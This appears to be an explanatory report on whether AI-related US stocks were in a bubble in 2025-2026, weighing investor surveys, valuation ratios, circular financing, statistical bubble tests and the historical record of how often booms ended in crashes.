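In November 2025, near the bottom of a dip, 45% of managers named an AI bubble as the biggest risk, and the Nasdaq 100 rose over the month after the dip. At the peak in October 2026, only 23% named it, and the index fell by almost a fifth within about six weeks. Two cases prove little, but a much longer record shows a similar pattern.

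*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compared six surveys of investors between 1963 and 2011. The participants included individual investors, newsletter writers and chief financial officers. All the groups tended to be optimistic at the same times, usually after shares had risen and prices were already high. They also put more money into stock funds when they were optimistic. Returns tended to be lower after periods of optimism, though this link was statistically weaker than the link between optimism and past returns.

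When fund managers become more worried about AI after a fall in stock prices, most of the change may be a reaction to the fall. Their survey answers are better evidence of the market's mood than of fundamental value.

Some economists doubt that survey answers are real forecasts, because a person who says shares will do badly may mean that shares feel risky. Answers are also a poor guide to how people invest. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio and colleagues (2021) matched survey answers from clients of the fund company Vanguard to their accounts. Clients who expected returns one percentage point higher held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their money in shares.

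### Short sales, insider sales and quarterly filings

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and later buys them back to return to the lender, making money if the price has fallen. Short sellers seem to be well informed on average. In *Which Shorts Are Informed?*, Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2008) examined orders on the New York Stock Exchange from 2000 to 2004. The most heavily shorted stocks did 1.16% worse than the least shorted over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting for risk.

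That is a short horizon, and betting against a boom for longer is dangerous. Somebody who shorts $100 of shares can make at most $100, but loses $100 if the price doubles and $200 if it triples. Some short sales are hedges rather than bets on a fall. A fund that expects AMD to do better than Nvidia may buy AMD and short Nvidia, whatever it thinks of chipmakers in general. A stock may therefore have few short sales because its critics are afraid to act, or many because it is a convenient hedge.

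Executives and directors know more about their companies than outsiders do, and US law makes them report their trades within two business days. *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (Lakonishok and Lee, 2001) found that shares in US companies from 1975 to 1995 did better after insiders bought, but that insiders' sales predicted very little. Insiders often sell to pay taxes or spread their risk, and many schedule sales months ahead. Jensen Huang sold Nvidia shares in the autumn of 2025 under a plan he had adopted that March, so the sales revealed nothing about his opinion of the autumn price.

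Large investment managers must also publish their US stock holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The filings list shares and some options but leave out short sales, and a manager may have sold all the listed holdings by the time the filing appears.

Disclosed positions are easy to misread, as a filing by Michael Burry's firm showed. Burry became famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2025 his firm, Scion Asset Management, reported put options on 5 million Palantir shares and 1 million Nvidia shares. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. The filing listed the positions at $912 million and $187 million, and news reports described a bet of more than $1 billion against AI. But firms must report an option at the value of the shares it covers, not the price they paid for it. Burry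 said he had paid about $9.2 million for the Palantir options, roughly 1% of the reported figure. They gave him the right to sell at $50 in 2027, when the shares had traded at about $182 at the end of September 2025. He was risking a small sum on a possible collapse, which he could have done even if he thought one unlikely.

### Why investors keep shares they think are overpriced

Experts who think AI shares are overpriced may knowingly delay selling, which can leave the price too high. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) presents a model of this delay. In the model, professional investors discover the overpricing one after another, and none of them knows how many others already have. The bubble bursts only when enough of them sell, so anyone who sells much earlier than the rest gives up further gains.

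Suppose an overpriced share is rising 4% a month and would fall 40% if the bubble burst. Holding it for another month is profitable on average as long as the chance of a crash that month is below about 9%, because 0.91 × 4% roughly equals 0.09 × 40%. An investor who is sure the share is overpriced can therefore still have a good reason to keep it.

In the model, even unimportant news can start a crash if it leads everybody to sell at the same time. A large sell-off in 2026 may therefore be the end of a bubble even if the news that people name as the trigger is too minor to justify it.

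*Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) looked for this behavior in the quarterly filings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. The funds' portfolios were weighted more heavily toward expensive technology stocks than the market was, and their exposure peaked in September 1999, about six months before the Nasdaq did. The funds also tended to cut their holdings of individual stocks before those stocks' prices collapsed. Because the filings omit short sales, Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked the funds' returns and found that short positions hadn't canceled out the technology holdings.

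Bad timing hurt some managers who avoided technology shares and some who bought them. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management avoided them, lost clients as other investors profited, and announced in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, that it was closing. George Soros's Quantum Fund bought technology shares in 1999 and lost heavily when they fell. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the fund, said its managers had thought the boom had longer to run.

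The October 2026 survey fits this explanation, since many managers expected an AI bubble in 2027, and most of those with unusual technology holdings held more than usual, not less. But the published totals don't show whether these were the same managers. Some may also have meant that AI shares were reasonably priced in 2026 and would become too expensive later.

Hedge funds don't seem to have timed the market in autumn 2026 as well as their predecessors did in 1999. They were selling US shares in mid-November, after prices had fallen a long way, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds sell US equities for second week as technology positions unwind*. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds return to buying US equities after month-long selloff* reports that they bought again only as the market recovered later that month. These are net figures for many funds, so some managers may have sold near the October peak.

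## Valuation ratios and the profits that prices assume

Surveys can show how many investors think AI shares are overpriced, but judging whether they are right requires comparing prices with profits. In November 2026 the usual ratios gave conflicting results. US shares were cheaper than their ten-year average when measured against the profits analysts expected over the next year, but almost as expensive as in the dot-com boom when measured against the profits of the past ten years.

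### How the ratios work

The price-earnings ratio, or P/E, is a share's price divided by the company's annual profit per share. A trailing P/E uses profit from the past 12 months, and a forward P/E uses analysts' forecasts for the next 12. UBS points out that forecasts can be unreliable and that past profits may not reflect future growth.

The choice of year matters most when profits are growing fast. The S&P 500 closed at 7,376.86 on November 6, 2026. MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) reported that FactSet, a financial data company, put the profits of companies in the index at $367.07 per unit of the index for 2026, and that analysts expected $427.70 for 2027. The index therefore traded at 20.1 times 2026 profits and 17.2 times expected 2027 profits.

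A share can have a high P/E without being overpriced. Under the formula for steady growth, the right forward P/E is the fraction of profit a company pays out, divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. When investors require an 8% return, a company that pays out half its profit should trade at about 17 times earnings if they expect 5% growth, and at 25 times if they expect 6%.

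Robert Shiller's cyclically adjusted P/E, or CAPE, divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profit over the past ten years. Averaging keeps one very good or bad year from distorting the ratio, but the average lags behind current profits when they have risen for lasting reasons.

Investors also invert the P/E to get an earnings yield, which they compare with the yield on ten-year US government bonds. A forward P/E of 17.7 gives an earnings yield of 5.65%. A small gap between the two yields suggests that shares offer little reward for their extra risk. The comparison is rough, because profits tend to rise with inflation and a bond's payments don't. Shiller's version subtracts the bond yield after inflation from the earnings yield based on the CAPE. GuruFocus' *Shiller PE* put this gap at 1.49 percentage points in April 2026. The gap was below zero in early 2000.

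### The ratios before and after the autumn falls

The figures for March 2000 are approximate. Those for November 20, 2026, are estimates that assume profit forecasts hadn't changed since November 6. A blank means no comparable figure is available.

| Measure | March 2000 | Late October 2025 | Before the autumn 2026 falls | November 5 to 6, 2026 | November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 forward P/E | 25 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 17.7 | 16.6 |
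| S&P 500 CAPE | 43 | 40 | 41 | 38.9 | 36.4 |
| Forward earnings yield minus ten-year bond yield, percentage points | −2.2 | +0.3 | | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Technology sector forward P/E | Nearly 50 | 32 | | 17 | |

FactSet's John Butters reported the October 2025 forward P/E of 23.1 and found that it had increased mainly because prices rose. The ratio later fell because profit forecasts grew faster than prices. Between the start of 2026 and October 21, it dropped 13.5% as forecasts rose 31% and the S&P 500 rose 13.3%, according to Yardeni Research figures in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026).

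By November 5 the S&P 500's forward price-to-earnings ratio was at its lowest since November 2023. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026) also gives a five-year average of 19.8 and a 15-year average of 17.6, so the market looked cheap compared with the past five years but not with the past 15.

The technology sector's forward P/E changed even more, falling below that of the whole index for the first time since 2017, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026). Keith Lerner of the investment firm Truist said that investors had priced in almost all the good news at 32 times earnings, and a lot of bad news at about half that ratio (金融界's *科技股估值9年来首次比大盘“便宜”* (2026)). *Wie nach Dotcom-Blase und Finanzkrise* (2026) compares the drop with those after the dot-com bubble and the financial crisis. But the ratio fell after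 2000 because technology shares collapsed, while most of the recent drop came from higher profit forecasts. In early November 2026 the Nasdaq 100 was close to its level of a year earlier.

The forward P/E and the CAPE disagree because the first uses the profits analysts expect and the second uses average profits over the past decade. Dividing the CAPE of 38.9 by the forward P/E of 17.7 shows that analysts expected profits of about 2.2 times that average. Part of the difference is due to accounting, since analysts leave out some write-offs that the CAPE includes. The forward P/E is the better guide if profits stay that high, but if they fall back toward their old average, shares were nearly as expensive as in 2000.

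Nvidia traded at 13 times expected earnings in early November, down from more than 30 a year before. It then lost more than a quarter of its value by November 20, which would have put the ratio below 10. Cisco, the network-equipment maker often compared with Nvidia, traded at over 100 times expected earnings in March 2000. For most of the 2020s, the seven largest US technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, cost over 30% more relative to earnings than other S&P 500 companies. By July 2026 the difference had fallen to about 10%, according to Morgan Stanley figures in 中财网.

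The market is also more concentrated than in 2000. The ten largest companies made up about 40% of the S&P 500's value in late 2025, compared with about 27% at the dot-com peak. These companies also earn a large part of the profits, so concentration doesn't show that they are overpriced, but it makes the index's P/E depend on a few forecasts. AI-related companies account for roughly half of the index's value by Bianco's count. If they also accounted for half of its expected profit and earned 40% less than expected, a forward P/E of 17.7 would rise to about 22 when recalculated with actual profits.

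### Working back from a price to the profit it requires

Another way to judge a price is to ask how much a company would have to earn to justify it. If the company pays no dividends, the calculation has three steps:

1. Choose an annual return. At 10% a year, an investment grows to 2.59 times its starting value in ten years, so a $5 trillion company must be worth $12.97 trillion.
2. Choose a P/E for the end of the period, by which time the company will probably be growing more slowly. Here it is 20.
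3. Divide. $12.97 trillion / 20 is about $650 billion of annual profit.

The required profit is P × (1 + r)ᵀ / M, where P is today's market value, r is the required return, T is the number of years and M is the final P/E.

| Assumptions | Annual profit needed in ten years |
|---|---|
| 10% return, final P/E of 20 | $650 billion |
| 8% return | $540 billion |
| 12% return | $780 billion |
| Final P/E of 15 | $860 billion |
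| Final P/E of 30 | $430 billion |
| 10% return, of which dividends provide 2 points | $540 billion |
| 12% return and final P/E of 15 | $1,040 billion |
| 8% return and final P/E of 30 | $360 billion |

Reasonable people could defend either of the last two rows, though one figure is almost three times the other. The calculation can't show whether a price is right, but it replaces a vague argument about a bubble with a forecast that people can check.

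Nvidia was worth $5 trillion in late October 2025, when its profit was about $100 billion a year. That profit had to grow about 20% a year to reach $650 billion in ten years. A year later, Nvidia reported $115.8 billion of revenue in a single quarter. If it kept 55% of that as profit, close to its margin in 2025, it was earning about $255 billion a year and needed to grow only 11% a year for nine years to reach the same target. This rapid growth weakens the argument that the October 2025 price was absurd because no company had ever earned $650 billion a year.

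It is harder for many companies to reach the target at once. Bianco's 41 AI-related companies were worth roughly $30 trillion in October 2026. On the same assumptions, they would need $3.9 trillion of annual profit by 2036, about as much as all US corporations earned before tax in 2025. Dividends and share buybacks would lower the profit required, the economy will be larger by then, and some of the profit will come from abroad. But the chipmakers' profits are a cost to the cloud companies, so the companies can't all prosper unless customers outside the group pay much more for AI.

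### When a low ratio is a bad sign

Chipmakers' profits rise and fall steeply. When chips are scarce, prices and profits soar, manufacturers build more factories, and the new supply brings prices down. A $100 share looks cheap at 10 times earnings if the company earned $10 a share in its best year. If profit then falls to $2 a share, the same price is 50 times earnings. Micron, the memory-chip maker, traded at about six times annual earnings in mid-2018. Its shares had halved by the end of that year, and its profit fell by more than half the following year.

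The main reason to distrust Nvidia's ratio of 13 is that it depends on expected earnings. Duprey (2026) warns in *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap* that a few shaky assumptions could quickly erase the apparent discount. Nvidia's revenue has just doubled, so investors who pay so little for each dollar of its expected profit probably doubt that the profit will last.

Accounting makes profits look better while a building boom is growing. When Microsoft buys $100 of chips, Nvidia immediately records $100 of revenue and perhaps $70 of profit. Microsoft spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips, so if it expects to use them for five years, it deducts $20 in the first year. The two companies' combined profit rises by $50 that year even if nobody pays for the AI. The other $80 comes off Microsoft's profits over the next four years, when Nvidia may have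 no matching sale. FactSet found that S&P 500 companies' profit margin in the third quarter of 2026 was the second highest in more than 15 years, which could reflect a lasting improvement or a peak.

Profit forecasts add a smaller error. MarketWatch reports that over the past 25 years, analysts have overestimated the S&P 500's annual profit by an average of 5.9% one year ahead. Correcting for that would raise a forward P/E of 17.7 to just under 19. Their forecasts for 2026, though, were much too low. In October 2025 they expected profits of $304.88 per unit of the index, and the figure in early December was 20% higher.

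### Why the ratios are poor at timing

The CAPE reached its highest level in 21 years in November 2021. The S&P 500 fell about 25% during 2022, which looked like a success for the measure, but by September 2024 the index was 21% above its November 2021 level. Less than three years is a short test of a measure that is mostly useful for predicting returns over a decade, so Michael Green, a fund manager quoted by Fortune (2024), was too harsh in calling the ratio ineffective.

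Investors who waited for the CAPE to return to its long-run average before buying shares would have missed large gains. Fortune reports that the ratio has been below that average for only a few months since the early 1990s, after the 2008 crash. It was well above average at the start of 2021, and the asset manager Dimensional calculates that US shares gained almost 49% after inflation between then and November 2025.

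Low ratios don't show that prices have stopped falling either. On November 5, 2026, technology shares already traded at a lower multiple of expected earnings than the S&P 500, and the Nasdaq Composite fell another 7% by November 20.

### Circular financing

Both the ratios and the required-profit calculation use reported sales as a sign of demand. Sales are a less reliable sign when financing is circular, meaning that a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys the supplier's products.

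Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of pre-tax profit. The investment doesn't reduce its profit, because accountants treat it as an asset. But the chipmaker ends up with $3 billion less cash and a stake in the developer. If investors value the chipmaker at 15 times its pre-tax profit, the deal could add $105 billion to its market value, even if the developer has no customers yet.

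Real deals have more parties. On November 18, 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic announced one that worked as follows:

1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.
2. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
3. Microsoft would supply that computing power with Nvidia systems, which it has to buy from Nvidia.
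4. Nvidia records its chip sales as revenue. Microsoft records cloud revenue as Anthropic uses the service, and can count the rest of the commitment among its contracted future sales.

The two suppliers could therefore have provided up to half of the money Anthropic had promised to spend. The other half had to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

Nvidia defended such investments in a memo to analysts that month. It said it didn't rely on financing its customers to increase sales, that the companies it invested in got most of their revenue from others, and that its investments so far that fiscal year equaled about 3% of its revenue. Supporters also argue that the deals speed up purchases customers would make anyway, and that a supplier has good reason to back a promising buyer.

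Circular financing can't explain most of Nvidia's growth. Nvidia agreed to put another $30 billion into OpenAI in early 2026, but that and its investment in Anthropic together came to less than a tenth of a year's revenue at its latest pace. However, Nvidia also supports customers in ways that don't appear as investments, such as guaranteeing their debts, and the same few AI developers account for much of the big cloud companies' future business. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge. Sales to businesses and consumers who have no stake in the suppliers are better evidence of that demand.

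### The case that prices were reasonable

The simplest argument against a bubble is that profits grew faster than share prices from late 2025, whereas in a typical bubble prices grow faster than profits. Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKETS CALL*, described an "earnings-led bull market" in which valuations were falling while earnings soared, and called the backlash against AI a speed bump. The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), an article from an AI-assisted news site, cites FactSet figures showing that, as of early November, third-quarter profits of S&P 500 companies were up 31.4% on a year earlier and 82% of the companies that had reported had beaten forecasts. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled.

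The later results were less impressive. FactSet found that companies were beating forecasts by the smallest margin since late 2022, and that the seven largest technology companies were growing more slowly than the other 493 companies in the index. Some reported profit also comes from non-cash gains on stakes in private AI companies. Much of the growth in chipmakers' profits comes from cloud companies' capital expenditure, so it confirms that the money was spent but doesn't show whether the investment will be profitable.

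### Pástor and Veronesi's defense of high prices

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue that investors may rationally pay a high price for a new technology because its growth is uncertain, and that the price may then collapse. A share that pays a $4 dividend next year is worth $100 if investors require an 8% return and are certain the dividend will grow 4% a year forever. If they think 2% and 6% growth are equally likely, the share is worth $67 in one case and $200 in the other, or $133 on average. Uncertainty raises the price by a third because faster growth adds more value than slower growth takes away. If investors then learn that growth will be 2%, the rational price falls by half, to $67.

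*Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) calculated how uncertain investors would have had to be about future profitability to justify the Nasdaq's peak prices. It found that level of uncertainty plausible, partly because it could also account for the shares' volatility. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) explains why prices may fall even when a technology succeeds. At first, the technology's failure would hurt only a few companies, and investors can spread that risk. As the whole economy adopts the technology, investors can no longer avoid the risk, so they require a higher return and prices fall. The paper found support for this in US railroad shares before the Civil War and in technology shares around 2000.

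The size of the effect depends on how long the uncertainty lasts, and no company can outgrow the economy forever. If growth of 2% or 6% lasts only ten years and then settles at 4%, the share in the example is worth $101 on average, so uncertainty adds almost nothing. To add about a quarter to the price, investors would have to consider ten years of 14% annual growth and ten years of 6% annual decline equally likely. That may be plausible for a young AI developer, but it is less so for a company already worth $5 trillion, which has less room to grow.

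Some prices in 2000 don't fit the theory. In March of that year 3Com, a network-equipment company, sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, at about one and a half Palm shares per 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95 and 3Com at $82, so investors were valuing the rest of 3Com at less than zero. Lamont and Thaler (2003) examined the case in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* Uncertainty about Palm's future should have affected both prices equally. The case proves that some buyers overpaid, but not that the whole Nasdaq was overpriced.

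The theory is also hard to test, because nobody can observe investors' uncertainty directly. It predicts volatile prices, but a bubble would produce them too. In mid-November 2026, losses spread from AI shares to nearly every sector. This is consistent with AI having become a risk to the whole market, but equally consistent with rising interest rates. Nvidia's ratio was low by then, so the theory, which explains high ratios, is more useful for companies whose value lies in distant profits.

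### What the central banks and the IMF concluded

The Bank of England warned on October 8, 2025 that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. It said share prices looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI, and that the five largest companies made up almost 30% of the S&P 500, the most in 50 years. It found that valuations based on past profits were comparable to the dot-com peak, but that those based on expected profits were less extreme. In December 2025 it repeated that US valuations were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble.

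In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made the stronger claim, based on its models, that the prices of shares and other risky assets were well above fundamental value. The joint-hypothesis problem applies here, since the models may be wrong. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter financial conditions, would reduce global growth that year by 0.4 percentage points.

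The ECB wrote in November 2026 that valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations for AI-related firms". It also warned that disappointing news about how widely or quickly people adopt AI could lower profit forecasts and spread losses to other markets. That warning could be right even if prices are not too high on average.

These institutions look for risks to the financial system and don't try to forecast share prices. Selling on the day of the Bank of England's October 2025 warning would not have saved an investor from a lasting loss, because the S&P 500's lowest close in November 2026 was still about 2% above its level on the day of the warning. By then, analysts' profit forecasts for the index's companies were about 40% higher.

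## Statistical tests for bubbles and the record of past booms

Valuation ratios depend on profit forecasts, which can be wrong. Some researchers avoid forecasts by testing whether a price has been accelerating as it would in a bubble. Others count how many past booms ended in crashes. The tests give conflicting results for AI shares. The counts suggest that about half of the steepest industry booms end in a crash within two years and crashes are much rarer after booms in whole national markets.

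### How the Phillips, Shi and Yu test works

The best-known test looks for a rational bubble, in which the part of the price above fundamental value grows at the discount rate, the annual return investors require. Suppose a share's fundamental value is $100 and grows 4% a year, investors require an 8% return, and the share trades at $110. The extra $10 grows 8% a year and makes up more and more of the price, so the price rises by a larger percentage each year.

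The econometricians Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu described a way to detect this acceleration in *Multiple Bubbles*, which they published in final form in 2015. It uses a regression of price changes on the previous price level:

Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + ψ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + ψₖΔyₜ₋ₖ + εₜ

Here y is usually the logarithm of the price or of the price-dividend ratio, and Δy is its change over one period, such as a month. The ψ terms allow recent changes to affect the next period's change, α is a constant, and ε is random news.

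The test depends on the sign of β. If β is zero, next month's change doesn't depend on the current price, and the price follows a random walk. If β is negative, the price tends to return to an earlier level. If β is positive, growth speeds up as the price climbs. For example, if β is 0.02 and the price has no tendency to rise at its starting level, it should rise about 1% a month once it is 65% above that level, and about 2% a month once it is 2.7 times that level.

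The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the shortest stretch of data to test. The usual rule is a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√T of the sample, where T is the number of observations. For ten years of monthly prices, T is 120 and the fraction is 0.174, or about 21 months.
2. Run the regression on every stretch of consecutive months at least that long. Ten years of data contain 5,050 such windows.
3. In each window, divide the estimate of β by its standard error. The test is right-tailed, meaning that only large positive values count as evidence of a bubble.
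4. Compare the largest value with a critical value. The highest of 5,050 results will often be large by luck, so researchers simulate many random walks, search each one in the same way, and find the level that only 5% of them exceed.
5. To date an episode, take each month in turn and find the largest value among the windows ending in that month. The episode starts when this figure rises above its critical value and ends when it drops back.

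The repeated windows solve a problem with older tests. Bertelsen, in *Comparing Tests for Identification of Bubbles*, explains that a test on the whole sample can miss a bubble that partly collapses along the way, because the collapse makes the price appear to return to normal.

*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to the dot-com boom, using the Nasdaq Composite's inflation-adjusted monthly level from 1975 to 2005. The test flagged May 1996 and then November 1999 to March 2000 as bubble periods. An investor who sold at the end of November 1999 would have missed a further gain of about 50%, but by October 2002 the index was two-thirds below the level at which they sold.

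However, the test statistic was 2.199, only slightly above the 5% critical value of 2.175. When Chen and colleagues extended the data to 2025, the statistic stayed the same but the critical value rose to 2.239, so the result for the dot-com bubble was no longer significant at the 5% level.

### Why fast-growing profits can trigger the test

A price can also accelerate because a company's prospects are improving at an increasing rate. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) names this as the method's main limitation, especially for young technologies. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to autumn 2026, so some acceleration in its share price would have been reasonable.

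Chen and colleagues measured how often the test gives false alarms by simulating a stock market with no bubble. In the simulations, a new technology raises dividend growth for some years before the effect fades. The present value of future dividends climbs faster and faster as the years of fastest growth approach. At the 5% level, the test should give a false alarm in 5% of simulations. It gave one in 93% of them when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to prices relative to dividends.

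They then tried to remove the effect of technology from real prices. Using data from the years before each boom, they estimated how the Nasdaq Composite had moved with productivity, investment in information technology (IT) and patents, and tested only the part of the price that these didn't explain. For the dot-com boom, the 1996 signal disappeared and an episode from December 1999 to March 2000 remained, but it was significant only at the 10% level. For 2020 to 2025 they found no bubble, and the index was on average about 17% below the level that the technology measures implied.

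IT investment has the largest effect in Chen and colleagues' estimates for the AI boom, where a 10% increase goes with a rise of about 23% in the Nasdaq's fundamental value. But companies have been spending enormous sums on AI data centers, and it is disputed whether that spending will pay off. Treating it as a sign of value could therefore make AI shares look more reasonably priced than they are. Chen and colleagues still found no bubble when they left IT investment out. However, they accept that a boom can raise any of their technology measures, so they present the result as a limit on what remains unexplained rather than as proof that there was no bubble.

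Testing the price-earnings ratio is a simpler way to allow for growing profits. Researchers at the asset manager Amundi found no "explosive valuation dynamics" in AI stocks. Their test did find a bubble in the ratios of dot-com shares, according to Wade's *The AI Installation Bubble*. Investment Officer's *AI Boom or Bubble?* reports that Amundi's AI-linked stocks returned 267.3% from 2023 to 2025 while their valuations fell. That is good evidence that the boom differed from the late 1990s, provided that the profits earned from building data centers last.

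### What the tests found in AI shares

Other researchers found bubbles. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, applied the standard test to the Nasdaq and its largest technology stocks. *The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector* (2025) applied it to leading US AI stocks. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, tested the S&P 500 and gold in *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?* (2025). Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, developed a version of the test that allows for changes in volatility.

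| Study | Data | Bubble periods found |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | Nasdaq and the seven largest US technology stocks, January 2017 to January 2025 | The Nasdaq and all seven stocks at some point; from December 2022, the Nasdaq and every stock except Apple |
| *The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector* | Leading US AI stocks, 2014 to 2025 | 2020 to 2022, and again after 2023 |
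| BIS | S&P 500 and gold, to late 2025 | Both in the months before December 2025 |
| Chen and colleagues, standard test | Nasdaq Composite, 1975 to 2025 | Only November 1999 to March 2000 |
| Chen and colleagues, single companies | The seven largest technology stocks | Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia; after allowing for revenue and research spending, only Tesla and Apple |
| Sarkar and Wells | 12 AI-related stocks and the Nasdaq, to early 2026 | Alphabet, TSMC and Micron from autumn 2025, still continuing; Nvidia from November 2023 to September 2024; none in the Nasdaq since 2020 |

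Basele and colleagues found a bubble in the Nasdaq after 2022, but Chen and colleagues didn't, even before adjusting for technology. This is probably partly because their samples differ in length. With data starting in 1975, the minimum-window rule requires windows of at least 50 months. The AI rally had lasted only about 38 months by the end of 2025, so every window also included at least a year of earlier prices. A sample that starts in 2017 allows much shorter windows. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same index by choosing different starting dates.

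Volatility can also cause false alarms, because large price swings can look like acceleration. Sarkar and Wells compared their version of the test with a 2011 forerunner of the standard one. For 2022 to 2026, the older test flagged 11 of the 12 stocks and theirs flagged six. About 10% of simulated random walks exceed their threshold, so about one of the 12 stocks should exceed it by chance. Only Micron's estimated acceleration was clearly above zero. The test also misses some bubbles, detecting between 64% and 98% of them in simulations that varied when a bubble began and ended.

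Judging by later prices, the dates from these tests are little help in deciding when to sell. In these tests, the end of a bubble means only that the price has stopped accelerating. The data in Basele and colleagues' study end in January 2025. The Nasdaq 100 then had a bear market but was back at a record by the end of June, and the Nasdaq Composite's lowest close of November 2026 was about 15% above its level at the end of January 2025. Sarkar and Wells date the end of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, although a chart in their paper shows the bubble running from January to August 2024. Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion that September and $5 trillion 13 months later.

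The S&P 500 rose at least 12% between the BIS publication in December 2025 and early October 2026, but by November 20 it had lost nearly all of that gain. BIS had cautioned that the test reliably detects past bubbles but does not show when a bubble will burst. The three episodes that Sarkar and Wells described as continuing are harder to judge. Chip shares later had their best quarter on record, then fell sharply in July and November, and Alphabet had its worst day ever in October.

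### The log-periodic power law model

The log-periodic power law model differs from the tests above in producing a date. The physicist Didier Sornette developed it with Anders Johansen in the 1990s. It assumes that traders who imitate one another make a price rise faster and faster, with swings that become more frequent as the bubble nears its end:

ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)ᵐ + C(t_c − t)ᵐ cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

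The left side is the logarithm of the price, and t_c is the critical time at which the bubble should end. According to *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025), B and m describe the acceleration, and C, ω and φ describe the swings. A is the log price at t_c. If m is 0.5, the underlying trend rises as much in the final month as in the previous three months. If ω is 9, the gap between peaks halves each time, so the peaks might come 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 months before the end. An analyst estimates t_c by looking for the parameter values that best fit past prices.

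*Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) lists the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2020 among the model's successes. Most of these are weak evidence, because fitting a curve to a crash that has already happened is much easier than predicting one. The 2020 example is especially doubtful because that crash was set off by a pandemic that traders' behavior in 2019 could not have reflected.

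Sornette's group has made at least one impressive forecast. In July 2009, it predicted that the boom in Chinese shares would probably end between July 17 and 27. The Shanghai index peaked on August 4 and lost more than 20% by the end of the month.

The main objection is that the formula is too flexible. It has seven adjustable numbers, and the analyst also chooses where the data begin, so several curves with different end dates may fit about equally well. Brée and Joseph (2013), in *Testing for Financial Crashes Using the Log Periodic Power Law Model*, fitted it to 11 crashes in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008. In only seven of the fits did the values fall within the ranges Johansen and Sornette had given as typical of crashes, although the model could have predicted the fall of 2008. The theory also allows a bubble to end without a crash, so a forecast date that passes without one doesn't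 refute it. A fair test would require a list of all forecasts published in advance, including the failures.

### How often booms have ended in crashes

Historical counts avoid most of these modeling choices, but researchers still have to define a boom and a crash. Greenwood and colleagues studied industries, while Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, studied national stock markets since 1900.

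| Sample | Boom | Crash | Booms that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industries, 1928 to 2012 (Greenwood and colleagues) | Doubled in two years and beat the market by 100 percentage points | Fell at least 40% from any point in the next two years | 21 of 40 (53%) |
| Industry sectors in 31 other countries, 1987 to 2012 (Greenwood and colleagues) | Same | Same | 53 of 107 (50%) |
| National markets (Goetzmann) | Doubled in one calendar year, after inflation | Lost at least half in the next year, or over five years | 4 of 58 (6.9%), or 10 of 58 (17.2%) |
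| National markets (Goetzmann) | Doubled over three years, after inflation | Same | 4.6% of 346, or 9.8% |

Goetzmann's figures are lower partly because a national market contains many industries, and they rarely all boom together. Greenwood and colleagues also chose more extreme cases by requiring an industry to beat the market by 100 percentage points. The crash rate was 20% among industries that beat the market by 50 points and 80% among those that beat it by 150 points.

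The definition of a crash matters just as much. Suppose a price doubles from $100 to $200 after the boom is first identified, and then falls to $80. Greenwood and colleagues would count a 60% crash if this happened within two years. Goetzmann compares later prices with the price at the end of the boom ($100), so he would record a 20% loss. The US market more than doubled in the three years to the end of 1997. Five years later, after the dot-com crash, the S&P 500 was about 9% lower than at the end of 1997, so Goetzmann's method doesn't count a crash after that boom.

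In Goetzmann's data, markets that had doubled over three years lost half their value over the next five years in 9.8% of cases, compared with 8.4% for all periods. Markets that had doubled in one year more often doubled again over the next five years (22.4%) than halved (17.2%). Most of these markets were in emerging economies or in Germany and Japan around the Second World War, so they are a loose guide to US shares in 2026.

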